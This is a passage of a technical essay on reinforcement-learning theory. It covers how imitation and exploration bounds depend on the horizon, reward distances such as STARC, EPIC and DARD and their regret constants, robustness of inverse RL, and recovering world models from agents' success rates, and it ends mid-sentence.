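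The guarantee can still depend on the horizon H if the list of M policies grows with H. For a table with S states and A actions, there are Aˢ deterministic policies that stay the same at every step, so ln M is S ln A. With a million states and ten actions, keeping p below 1 per cent takes about 230 million demonstrations. If the policy may also change from one step to the next, ln M is HS ln A, and for H = 100 the learner needs 23 billion. The guarantee is therefore independent of the horizon only if the list doesn't grow with H, for example because the learner uses the same policy at every step. Even then, the guarantee for a table depends on S.

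The argument also requires the expert's policy to be on the list. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot represent the expert's policy. More demonstrations cannot reduce these learners' error to zero, so errors compound again. Interaction helps in this case because the learner can see the states its own mistakes lead to and practise recovering from them.

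### When actions are continuous

Log loss works here because there are finitely many actions, so a learner can choose exactly the same action as the expert. A robot arm's movements vary continuously, and a learned movement will almost never equal the expert's exactly. The probability of departing from the expert during an episode is then close to 1 from the start, so the guarantee has to depend on the size of the errors instead.

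Simchowitz and colleagues prove that these errors can grow exponentially with H, even in systems where the effects of a disturbance decay exponentially. Their lower bound applies to every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone and produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the state.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the two systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the experts poorly. A policy that imitates the demonstrations well therefore makes at least one of the systems unstable. The proof depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If the dynamics are known, there are procedures that avoid the problem, though they may not be efficient.

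Exponential error growth is much harder to offset with better training than quadratic growth. If an error grows by 10 per cent per step, an initial error of one millionth reaches 1 after about 145 steps. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller delays this by only about 72 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a hard case of a stable system. Errors compounded badly with ordinary cloning. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Random commands, or no commands at all, gave larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and both approaches ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

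The lower bound does not apply to action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once, because the policy no longer chooses each action from the current state alone. Sufficiently varied expert data also help, by giving ordinary cloning a guarantee with limited compounding. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies in response to these lower bounds. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself may be unstable, no method using only a fixed set of demonstrations avoids exponential compounding in the worst case.

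### Learning by exploration with a total reward of one

The horizon also appears in the regret of a learner that explores for itself, although some of this dependence only reflects the scale of the returns. UCBVI's main term is √(HSAT). Over K episodes, T equals KH, so this is H√(SAK). Dividing by H, the largest possible return of an episode, leaves √(SAK). The lower bound for contextual bandits, where each episode consists of a single choice, is of the same order.

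The optimal tabular rate for discounted rewards behaves in the same way. If the error is measured as a fraction of the largest return, the rate's factor of 1/(1−γ)³ shrinks to 1/(1−γ). The remaining factor is the length of one discount horizon, so it disappears when experience is counted in stretches of that length instead of single steps.

Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal were not satisfied with this explanation. In *Open Problem* (2018), they noted that sample complexity seemed to depend on the horizon only "at a superficial level", although people find long tasks hard. They suspected that the theorems' assumptions had hidden the difficulty. Many of the proofs assume that the reward at each step is at most 1/H, so no single step matters much in a long episode. In the corridor, by contrast, the entire reward comes from one move. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that if the only limit on rewards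 is that their total stays below 1, a learner needs at least on the order of SAH/ε² episodes, H times as many as in a contextual bandit.

Wang and colleagues disproved the conjecture in 2020 with a method whose required number of episodes grows like S⁵A⁴/ε³ and depends on H only through a power of log H. They built a finite set of policies that approximates all the good ones and used the collected data to simulate each of them, but the method takes exponential computing time. Zhang, Ji and Du then used the original version of MVP to achieve regret of order √(SAK) + S²A in polynomial time, up to logarithmic factors that include log H (*Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, 2020).

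Two assumptions make this possible. First, the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, so the variance of the return is at most 1/4, however many steps contribute to it. Second, the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so visits to the same state and action at steps 3 and 900 help estimate the same probabilities. If the probabilities can change from step to step, as in the later analysis of MVP, the regret must contain an extra factor of √H, which rescaling the rewards cannot remove.

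The bound scales less well with the number of states, S. For a million states and ten actions, the S²A term alone requires about 10¹³ episodes before the bound falls below the total reward available. UCBVI's corresponding term, S²AH, requires about 10¹⁵ episodes when H = 100.

Later work removed even the logarithm of H, but with bounds that grow quickly with the number of states S. The first such result, from 2021, requires a number of episodes exponential in S. In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain regret of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³, with logarithmic factors that do not contain H. The main term, √(SAK), is optimal in S, A and K.

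Much of the difficulty is that the best achievable value of a state depends on how many steps remain, so an estimated transition row has to work for H different sets of values. These values can only fall as fewer steps remain. If one rounds them down to multiples of a small number η, the rounded value of each of the S states can change at most 1/η times, so there are at most 1 + S/η different sets of rounded values, however long the episode is. Simple rounding can inflate the variance, so Zhou and colleagues treat values close to the average separately.

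The S⁸A³ term makes this mainly a result about what is possible in principle. In the environment with a million states, the term is 10⁵¹. Ignoring constants and other logarithms, it is smaller than MVP's S²A log H only if log H exceeds S⁶A². For the eleven-cell corridor, H would need more than three million digits. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm can eliminate the term or whether a lower bound will show that learning in an MDP involves an unavoidable initial loss that learning in a contextual bandit does not.

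### Errors per step and data per episode

The classic bounds and the horizon-free ones are compatible because they hold different quantities fixed. The simulation lemma and the H²ε bound fix the error per step. If the task then becomes ten times longer, there are ten times as many chances to make a serious mistake, and the two-state model and the fork show that the loss can grow accordingly. The horizon-free theorems fix the number of episodes or demonstrations. Longer episodes then also contain more data, which can compensate for the extra chances to make a mistake.

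A test result such as "agrees with the expert on 99.9 per cent of steps" measures error per step, so the full horizon factor applies unless the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. Applying the horizon-free result for cloning instead requires knowing how many complete demonstrations the policy fits and how many candidate policies the training could have chosen from.

The other factor of H in the classic bounds reflects the scale of the rewards. Dividing it out can mislead when the losses are harms. If every step can cause one unit of harm, a normalised loss of 1 per cent amounts to 10 units over 1,000 steps and 10,000 units over a million.

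## Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

The guarantees so far apply to loss under a correctly specified reward. For many tasks nobody can write such a reward down, so developers fit a model of it to demonstrations or to people's comparisons between outcomes, and then optimise a policy against that model. The amount of true reward this policy can lose depends on the distance between the learned reward and the true one, so a theorem about the loss needs a measure of that distance.

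Subtracting one reward from the other does not show how differently they rank behavior. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values but not the decisions it leads to, while a very small reward and its negative are close in every entry but rank all policies in opposite orders. Comparing the trained policies can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. If the learned reward ranks the states A, C, B, the agent still goes to A and appears reliable until A becomes unreachable, when it goes to C even though the user would prefer B.

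STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to avoid these problems. The distances compare how two rewards rank all policies in a given environment.

### From two rewards to one number

By an earlier theorem, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by a combination of three changes.

- Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.
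- Redistribution over next states changes what the possible outcomes of an action pay but keeps their average. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 1 in both cases is equivalent to paying 2 in one and 0 in the other.
- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Shaping can make a reward unrecognisable without changing how it ranks policies. In the eleven-cell corridor, the original reward is a single prize for entering the dock. With γ = 0.9, let Φ be the best achievable return from each cell, and 0 at the dock. The shaped reward is then 0 for every forward move, including the one that enters the dock, and between −0.04 and −0.19 for every move back.

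A STARC distance removes all three changes before it compares anything.

1. A linear function maps all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution to one representative. It can pick the one with the smallest L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Another option, called VAL (value-adjusted levelling), fixes some policy and replaces the reward for each action with the action's advantage. This is the gain in expected return from taking the action once and then following the policy, compared with following the policy throughout.
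2. Dividing the result by its norm removes the scale. The norm can be L2, L1 (the sum of absolute values) or any other. A reward that treats all policies alike is zero after the first step and stays zero.
3. The distance is the norm of the difference between the two results, and this norm need not be the one from step 2.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) takes the smallest-L2 representative of each reward, uses the L2 norm both to normalize the representatives and to measure the distance between them, and halves the result. The distance is then 0 between rewards that rank policies identically and 1 between rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

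### Soundness and completeness

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward R₁, and J₂(π) its return under the learned reward R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Replacing one policy with another that scores at least as high under the learned reward causes a normalised regret of at most U·d. The definition covers every such replacement, including those made by training that stops long before reaching the best policy.

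A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some replacement of this kind causes a loss of at least L·d. Completeness therefore means that a large distance proves a large loss is possible, while soundness means that a small distance is enough for safety.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. Any two such distances d₁ and d₂ agree up to constants. Completeness makes the worst-case normalised regret at least L₁d₁, and soundness makes it at most U₂d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and vice versa. They conclude that STARC distances are essentially unique and that nobody should expect to improve on them much. This conclusion applies only within a single environment, because U and L may differ between environments.

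### Following U through the proof

The proof of soundness builds U in four steps.

1. If two rescaled rewards differ by at most δ in any entry, the returns of any policy differ by at most δ/(1−γ), since the discounted differences add up over the run.
2. The distance may use a different norm from the largest entry. In a space of finite dimension, any norm is at most a constant times any other, so the largest entry of the difference is at most K·d for some K.
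3. If every policy's two returns agree to within B, a replacement that does not lower the learned return costs at most 2B of the true return.
4. This loss is in units of the norm from the rescaling step, while the theorem needs it in units of the gap between the best and worst return. That gap is also a norm on the representatives, so a second appeal to the equivalence of norms supplies a constant K′.

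Together these give U = 2KK′/(1−γ). The discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears explicitly in this formula, but the number of states enters only through K and K′. Equivalence of norms guarantees conversion constants for any one space, but they can grow with the space's dimension. For example, a vector of N ones has a largest entry of 1, an L2 norm of √N and an L1 norm of N. Here the dimension is S²A, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

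### One state that matters among a million

A simple environment with N states and two actions shows how large U has to be. The next state is always uniformly random, whatever the agent does. In state s, the first action gives a reward of w(s) and the second gives −w(s), so the reward function is specified by N weights.

In an environment with N states, suppose the true reward has weight 1 in state 1 and 0 everywhere else. The learned reward also has weight 1 in state 1, but has weight 1/(N − 1) in each of the others. The angle θ between the two reward vectors satisfies tan θ = 1/√(N − 1). After both vectors are scaled to unit length, half the L2 distance between them is sin(θ/2), or about 1/(2√N), which is about 0.0005 for a million states.

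The policy that takes the first action in state 1 and the second action everywhere else is optimal under the true reward. Under the learned reward, its return is 0 because its gain in state 1 exactly offsets its N − 1 small losses. The reverse policy, which takes the second action in state 1 and the first everywhere else, is as bad as possible under the true reward, but its learned return is also 0. The learned reward therefore doesn't distinguish the best policy from the worst, and a slightly larger error in the small weights would give the worst policy the higher return.

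Since the loss is total at a distance of 1/(2√N), U must be about 2√N, or 2,000 for a million states. It never has to be larger in this environment, because the sum of N absolute values is at most √N times their L2 norm. The square root arises because the L2 norm squares each error before adding, while a policy's return adds the errors without squaring them. A million errors of one millionth each have an L2 norm of only 0.001, but they sum to 1.

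The constant in the proof is much worse. With the best general values of K and K′ for this environment, it is 2√2 · N^1.5, or 2.8 billion for a million states. The discount factor cancels because the gap between the best and worst return is also proportional to the discount horizon. A factor of 1.4 million comes from the proof, and the remaining factor of 2,000 comes from the choice of the L2 norm.

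An agent that fully optimised this learned reward would lose nothing, because the first action is best everywhere under the learned reward and never harmful under the true one. But full optimisation is not safe in general. Suppose the true reward also has weight 1/(N − 1) in each of the other states, and the learned reward has the wrong sign in all of them. The best policy for the learned reward then loses half of everything at stake, even though the halved L2 distance is only 1/√N, or 0.001.

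The L2 distance can also be large when the regret is small. Suppose the true reward has weight 1 in all million states, and the learned reward has weight 2,001 in state 1 and 1 elsewhere. Their distance is 0.53, more than a thousand times the distance in the first example. But under the learned reward, the extra weight on state 1 can offset mistakes in at most about 2,000 of the million states, so the normalised regret cannot exceed 0.002. The constant L in the completeness theorem must therefore shrink as N grows.

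### Trying another norm

Using the L1 norm in both steps gives the first example a distance that reflects how dangerous it is. The rescaled learned reward has half of its weight in state 1 and the other half spread over the remaining states, so its halved L1 distance from the true reward is 0.5. Total loss at this distance means U = 2, which is enough for every N. The L1 norm works here because it is proportional to the gap between the best and worst return when all states occur equally often.

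If some states come up more often than others, U can grow again. Suppose one state accounts for half of all steps and another for one step in a million. The true reward depends only on the rare state, and the learned reward adds a weight of 0.000002 in the common one. Because the common state comes up 500,000 times as often, this weight affects the return as much as the entire true reward does, so total loss is possible at a distance of about 0.000002. In general, if the most visited state comes up r times as often as the least visited, U for the L1 norm lies between 1 + r and 2r.

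Weighting each state by how often it comes up would fix this example, but in most environments those frequencies depend on the policy. Skalse and colleagues describe this dependence with a policy's occupancy measure, which lists the expected number of times the policy makes each transition, with later occurrences discounted. The policy's return is the sum of each entry times that transition's reward. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex shape with flat sides, and two rewards are similar to the extent that they increase in the same direction across that shape. A norm that suits every environment should therefore depend on the shape.

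### A distance with the same constants everywhere

One such norm, the gap between the best and worst return, already appears in the soundness proof. Skalse and colleagues show that this gap is a norm on the representatives, so their definition allows it for both rescaling the rewards and measuring the distance between them. Let j₁ and j₂ be a policy's returns under the two rescaled rewards, each of which has a gap of 1. The distance d is the largest value of j₁ − j₂ over all policies minus the smallest.

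With this choice, U = 1. Take two policies with j₂(π₂) ≥ j₂(π₁). By the definition of the largest and smallest values,

j₁(π₁) − j₂(π₁) ≤ largest, and j₂(π₂) − j₁(π₂) ≤ −smallest.

Adding the two inequalities gives

[j₁(π₁) − j₁(π₂)] + [j₂(π₂) − j₂(π₁)] ≤ d.

The second bracket is not negative, so the first, which is the normalised regret, is at most d.

The constant L is 1/2, by a geometric argument. We shift both returns to run from 0 to 1 and plot each policy as the point (j₁, j₂) in a square.

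1. The points form a convex set, because any weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. The set touches all four sides of the square, since each return attains both 0 and 1.
2. Let (x, y) be the point where j₁ exceeds j₂ by the most. Draw a line from a point of the set on the left side of the square to one on the top. Both ends lie on or above the diagonal, so j₁ ≤ j₂ along the whole line.
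3. If the line starts at or above height y, its left end has j₁ = 0. Otherwise it crosses height y at a point where j₁ ≤ y. Either way, there is a policy whose learned return is at least y and whose true return is at most y.
4. Switching to that policy from (x, y) does not lower the learned return and costs at least x − y of the true return.
5. The same argument with the bottom and right sides covers the point where j₂ exceeds j₁ by the most. The two excesses add up to d, so one of them is at least d/2.

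The worst-case normalised regret therefore lies between d/2 and d in every finite environment and for every discount factor. Neither constant can be improved, because exactly opposite rewards are at distance 2 and the regret cannot exceed 1, and in the first example of the previous environment the distance and the regret are both 1.

The table gives the values of U for that environment, with the L2 and L1 distances halved.

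| Number of states | L2, from the proof | L2, actually needed | L1 | Best minus worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,828 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 million | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 billion | 2,000 | 2 | 1 |

U therefore grows because of the chosen norm, and a better norm removes this growth. The claim that STARC distances cannot be improved much also needs qualifying, because in the environment with a million states, two STARC distances differ by a factor of 2,000 on the same pair of rewards.

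Computing the new distance requires planning in the environment. One has to find the best and worst policies for the true reward, the learned reward, and the difference between the two after rescaling, which makes six planning problems. These are manageable in a tabular environment with known transition probabilities. In a large or unknown environment, they are as hard as reinforcement learning itself, and a planner that misses the best policy for the difference can underestimate the distance, making the learned reward look safer than it is. The computation also requires the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues note is rarely available outside benchmarks.

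A theorist could instead prove that a learning method makes the distance small without computing it. Most such proofs would start from a bound on the errors in individual rewards, and converting that into a bound on the distance makes the result depend on the size of the environment again. In the first example, every weight is correct to within about one millionth of the largest weight, and total loss is still possible. If only the accuracy of each entry is known, no choice of norm can help.

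### EPIC and DARD

STARC followed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), by Gleave and colleagues. EPIC cancels potential shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two results over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions. Computing it exactly requires every transition, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as feasible only in small environments, although sampling gives an approximation.

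EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so one can apply it before knowing where a system will run. Its regret bound concerns the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Under the true reward R, that policy loses at most

16K‖R‖ / (1−γ) times the EPIC distance,

where ‖R‖ is the L2 norm of the true reward. K is the largest ratio between the probability that either reward's optimal policy makes a transition at some step and the probability of that transition under the coverage distribution. Such coverage ratios also appear in guarantees for learning from human preferences. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as S²A.

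If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ‖R‖ is 1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1−γ). With the worst-case K, the bound is therefore vacuous unless the EPIC distance is below 1/(8S²A). This threshold is 0.0005 for the corridor's 11 states and two actions, and about 10⁻¹⁴ for a million states and ten actions. The thresholds are this small partly because the bound is looser than it needs to be. EPIC distance is a root-mean-square quantity, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows √K in place of K, which raises the second threshold to about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

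Skalse and colleagues extend the bound to all pairs of policies but object that it measures regret relative to the norm of the reward, which can be huge even when the gap between the best and worst return is tiny. For example, suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and both the true and the learned reward are 1,000 in one state and −1,000 in the other. These values average to zero and affect no policy's return, but they dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance can be close to 0 even if the two rewards are exactly opposite everywhere else. EPIC is therefore not sound when regret is normalised by the gap in returns, whatever the constant.

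EPIC also provides no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give one for arbitrary environments. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, and rewards depend only on the state, then all policies are equally good and errors in the reward cause no regret. Skalse and colleagues describe two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment but have a positive EPIC distance.

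An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows how much the coverage distribution matters in practice. In a maze task, they built a reward called Mirage that equals the true one except near one rarely visited state, where it gives more reward than the goal does. With transitions from a random policy, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 for a reward learned by regression. Yet training on Mirage gave an average return of −30.4, against −5.5 for the regression reward and −5.2 for the true reward. With transitions from an expert, Mirage's distance was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance from the true reward to itself. Only a mixture of random and expert behaviour covered the relevant state well enough to give a large distance, 0.397.

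*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), which uses the transition probabilities to avoid evaluating a learned reward far outside its training data. The paper does not derive a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD can still depend on rewards for impossible transitions. In their example, the environment moves through three states in a fixed cycle. Both rewards are zero on every possible transition, but the DARD distance between them is positive because they differ on impossible ones.

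### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures. Most combined a method for removing shaping, a norm for rescaling and a norm for the distance. They generated random environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. For each pair, they computed the regret of using one reward's optimal policy under the other, normalised it and averaged it over both directions.

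EPIC's correlation with this regret was 0.778 and DARD's was 0.782. A STARC distance using VAL reached 0.856 with the L2 norm and 0.873 with the L1 norm. The best measure, at 0.876, was not strictly a STARC distance, because it removed shaping but not redistribution. Rescaling mattered more than any of these choices, since no version of VAL exceeded 0.171 without it.

L1 did better than L2, which agrees with the calculation above, but the experiment cannot show how the constants grow because every environment had the same number of states. With 32 states, the L2 constant of the earlier example is only about 11. Most of the random rewards were also spread over all transitions, whereas the example depends on a reward concentrated in one state. The experiment did not include the gap between the best and worst return as a norm.

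In a second test, Skalse and colleagues estimated distances in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a continuous state space, where the theorems do not apply. They used VAL with the L2 norm and did not halve the result, so distances run from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward has a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The negative of the true reward has a distance of 2, and the estimate was 1.71. They attribute the first error to sampling noise, which cannot cancel because the calculation makes every deviation positive. The estimates still put all the rewards in the expected order, which is enough for choosing between reward models, but an estimate of 0.90 is almost useless for a guarantee, even with U = 1.

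### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The constants also affect later work that uses these distances. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from how they act, using a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward produces a policy. Boltzmann rationality, a common model, makes better actions exponentially more likely, at a rate that depends on a temperature parameter. Such models are always somewhat wrong for humans, and Skalse and Abate study how much these errors matter. They call a model ε-robust to an error if the inferred reward is always within distance ε of the true reward despite that error.

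The results are mostly negative. If the algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, none of the standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. For example, a person might be able to go from one state to a third either directly or through a second. If we add 0.98x to the reward for entering the second state and subtract x from the reward for leaving it, the changes cancel for a person with a discount factor of 0.98, so their behaviour is the same for every x. At a discount factor of 0.99, the detour loses 0.01x in value. With x = 1,000, that is 10 units, enough to reverse most preferences between ordinary rewards.

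A slightly wrong model of the transition probabilities has the same effect, through redistribution instead of shaping. In one example, two rewards are identical in a slippery grid, where moves sometimes go astray, but opposite in a grid where every move succeeds. Small errors in the observed policy are also a problem, because a continuous behavioural model can produce almost identical policies from opposite rewards if the part of the reward that affects the ranking is small enough. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of candidate rewards may avoid some of these failures, provided the set still contains the true reward.

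If only the temperature is wrong in a Boltzmann-rational model, the inferred reward ranks policies exactly as the true one does. The distance is then 0, and the regret is 0 however large U is, so this result holds in environments of any size.

Robustness with a positive ε is less useful. The paper restates that U and L exist without giving their values, and for the L2 distance U can be 2√N. With a million states, an ε of 0.01 would bound normalised regret by 20, and ε would have to be at most 0.00005 to guarantee regret of no more than 10 per cent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes these results in a broader framework that also uses STARC distances, so the same conversion applies there.

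The negative result in the discount example reflects a real possible loss, unlike the false alarm above, which had an L2 distance of 0.53 but a regret of at most 0.002. Setting x to a very large positive or negative number gives two nearly opposite rewards that produce the same behaviour. These rewards are almost 2 apart in the distance based on best and worst returns, so any single guess is at a distance of nearly 1 or more from at least one of them. If that one is the true reward and L = 1/2, some change of policy that does not lower the return under the guess loses almost half of everything at stake, or more. This holds for any number of states.

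## Recovering an agent's model of the world from its success rate

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of the environment to get from behaviour to a reward. The inference can also run the other way: if we know which goals an agent pursues and how reliably it achieves them, its choices tell us something about the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose an agent achieves every goal of depth up to n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines each transition probability P to within

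√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

Here δ is a failure rate relative to the best agent, where 0 means that the agent is as good as possible.

The hope is that this theorem can be used for safety. Many proposals for checking an AI system's plans require an accurate model of the environment, which people may be unable to build where a capable agent works. The theorem suggests that they could extract the model from the agent itself, and that the model gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable. The formula has a uniform constant because it contains no S, A or discount factor, but the size of the environment still enters through the terms "every goal" and "depth".

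### Either-or goals

A goal in this theorem is a sequence of subgoals that the agent must meet in order, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher in the next step". Its depth is the number of subgoals. A composite goal contains several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. There is no reward and no time limit.

To find the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, a tester asks the agent to bet.

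1. The agent has to take action a in state s a total of N times, returning to s after each attempt.
2. Its very first action places the bet. If it starts with action L, it succeeds if at most k of the N attempts lead to s′. If it starts with R, it succeeds if more than k do.
3. After the bet, the agent can only make sure that it gets back to s. Its best chance of success is therefore F(k) if it bets L, and 1 − F(k) if it bets R, where F(k) is the probability of at most k successes in N independent trials.
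4. The tester raises k from 0 and notes the first value at which the agent bets L. Dividing this value by N gives the estimate of P.

With N = 10 and P = 0.3, F(2) is 0.38 and F(3) is 0.65, so the best agent switches to L at k = 3 and the estimate is 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may take the worse bet whenever it is at least half as good as the better one, so it can switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. For the general case, Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random count is far from its mean. Each attempt uses two subgoals and the bet uses one, so a goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1.

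The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the state exactly and can get from any state to any other. Without this last condition, the agent might be unable to return to s for the next attempt. The condition also excludes some of the worst dangers, such as a robot destroying itself, because the robot could not return to its earlier states.

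The result depends on the depth of the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be learned about any P from the policy of a myopic agent, which pursues only goals it must meet on the next step. Such an agent only has to compare the actions available in its current state. If every action leads to s′ with the same probability, every choice is optimal, whether that probability is 0.0001 or 0.9.

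### Rare hazards

To locate P = 0.5 to within 0.01 when δ = 0, the formula requires a depth of about 5,000, or 2,500 attempts. For the best agent, 100 attempts are enough, because it switches exactly at the median, which is within 1 of NP, and its error is therefore less than 1/N. The formula is more useful for imperfect agents. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best one needs only twice the depth.

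Small probabilities are much harder to recover. Suppose an action causes an accident with probability 10⁻⁴. To estimate this probability to within half its value, the formula requires a depth of about 80,000. The formula is loose by only a factor of two here, because an error of 1/N still requires 20,000 attempts. With fewer than 6,932 attempts, the chance of no accidents is above one half, so "at most k" is the better bet for every k. The best agent then makes the same bets as it would if accidents were impossible.

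Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited depth or a positive failure rate need not learn low-probability transitions. This is a serious gap for safety, because the theorem's constraints are weakest for rare dangers.

Some of this difficulty comes from the choice of test goals. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at all goals up to depth n, and some of the untested ones would give more information about rare events. If the environment also contains a transition known to work like a fair coin toss, the tester can offer the agent a choice between an accident on the next attempt and r heads in a row. When P is 10⁻⁴, the best agent prefers 13 heads to the accident, but prefers the accident to 14 heads. P must then lie between 0.000061 and 0.000122, and the midpoint of that range is within 50% of the true value. The deeper of the two goals, the one with 14 heads,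 has a depth of 29.

| Probability of the accident | Depth required by the formula | Depth at which the proof's goals first detect it | Depth using coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 793 | 139 | 15 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 13,865 | 29 |
| 0.000001 | 8 million | 1.4 million | 41 |

(All figures are for δ = 0. The second and fourth columns are for an estimate within half of the true value.)

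With coin tosses, the required depth grows with the logarithm of 1/P instead of with 1/P itself. The difficulty is then in checking that the agent is as competent as the theorem assumes. The best agent wins the bet on 13 heads about once in 8,000 tries, and the bet on the accident once in 10,000. Telling those two success rates apart would take about a million runs, which is enough to estimate the probability of the accident by counting how often it happens.

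### Where the environment's size is hidden

Depth is the number of subgoals, and a single subgoal can take any number of steps. In an environment with a million states where the next state is always uniformly random, the agent returns to a given state about once in a million steps, so a goal with 2,500 attempts from that state takes about 2.5 billion steps.

The number of test goals grows too. The tester needs one goal for each threshold k and each combination of state, action and next state, or on the order of n·A·S² goals. For a million states, ten actions and 2,500 attempts, that is 2.5 × 10¹⁶. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search over k is faster. That would leave about 10¹⁴ goals, each of which the agent must handle competently.

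Using fewer goals loses most of the information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much a policy reveals if it is optimal for just one reward. In an environment with S states and A actions, there are Aˢ deterministic policies. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, each policy is equally likely to be the best one, so learning which one is best provides exactly S log₂ A bits about the environment. For a million states and ten actions, this is 3.3 million bits about 10¹³ unknown probabilities.

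Planning with the extracted model requires whole rows of transition probabilities to be accurate, because the simulation lemma depends on the total error in a row. If an action can lead to any of S states with equal probability, summing the formula over the row bounds the total error by √(2(S−1)/((n−1)(1−δ))). A row's total error can never exceed 2, so the bound is vacuous until the depth reaches about S/2, even for the best agent. If each action has at most five possible outcomes, S − 1 becomes 4, and the bound no longer depends on the size of the environment. A depth of about 800 then keeps each row's total error below 0.1. Many environments are sparse in this sense, so this is the most encouraging case for the theorem.

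### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states, five actions and at most five outcomes per state-action pair. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The extraction method took only the agents' policies as input and used a simpler kind of either-or goal, which compares a run of consecutive successes with a run of consecutive failures.

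The average error fell from 0.171, for the least trained agents and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for the most trained agents and depths of 200 or more. Increasing the depth beyond 100 hardly helped. Training mattered more. At a depth of 600, increasing it from 500 to 10,000 steps reduced the error from 0.155 to 0.031. This makes sense because testing an agent on deeper goals can't reveal knowledge it never acquired.

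At every level of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem's bound was infinite. The extraction still worked, and its error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth that the agents could handle with an average failure rate of 4 per cent. In this environment, a low average failure rate was evidently enough for the extraction to work.

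The experiment has two limitations. The agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, so the results show that the extraction method works, but not that agents trained without a model contain one. The test goals are also extremely hard to achieve. If P is 0.3, even the best policy completes a run of 300 failures less than once in 10⁴⁶ tries. Nobody could measure an agent's failure rate on such a goal by watching it, so one has to calculate the rate from the true transition probabilities, which the method is supposed to find.

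### Average regret and the zero guess

The experiment suggests replacing the worst case with an average, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a theorem that does so. The theorem also covers agents that choose their actions at random. The regret on a goal is again the shortfall relative to the best agent, and δ̄ is the unweighted average of this regret over all thresholds and all triples of state, action and next state.

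The proof starts from a single bet. Suppose one option wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m. An agent that picks the worse option with probability w then has a regret of w · 4m/(1+2m). Unless the bet is close, low regret therefore means that the agent rarely chooses wrongly. Only thresholds near the median produce close bets, and their number grows like √N. Adding up the agent's probabilities of betting "more than k" over all thresholds thus locates the median approximately. For any margin m between 0 and ½, the average error over all triples is at most

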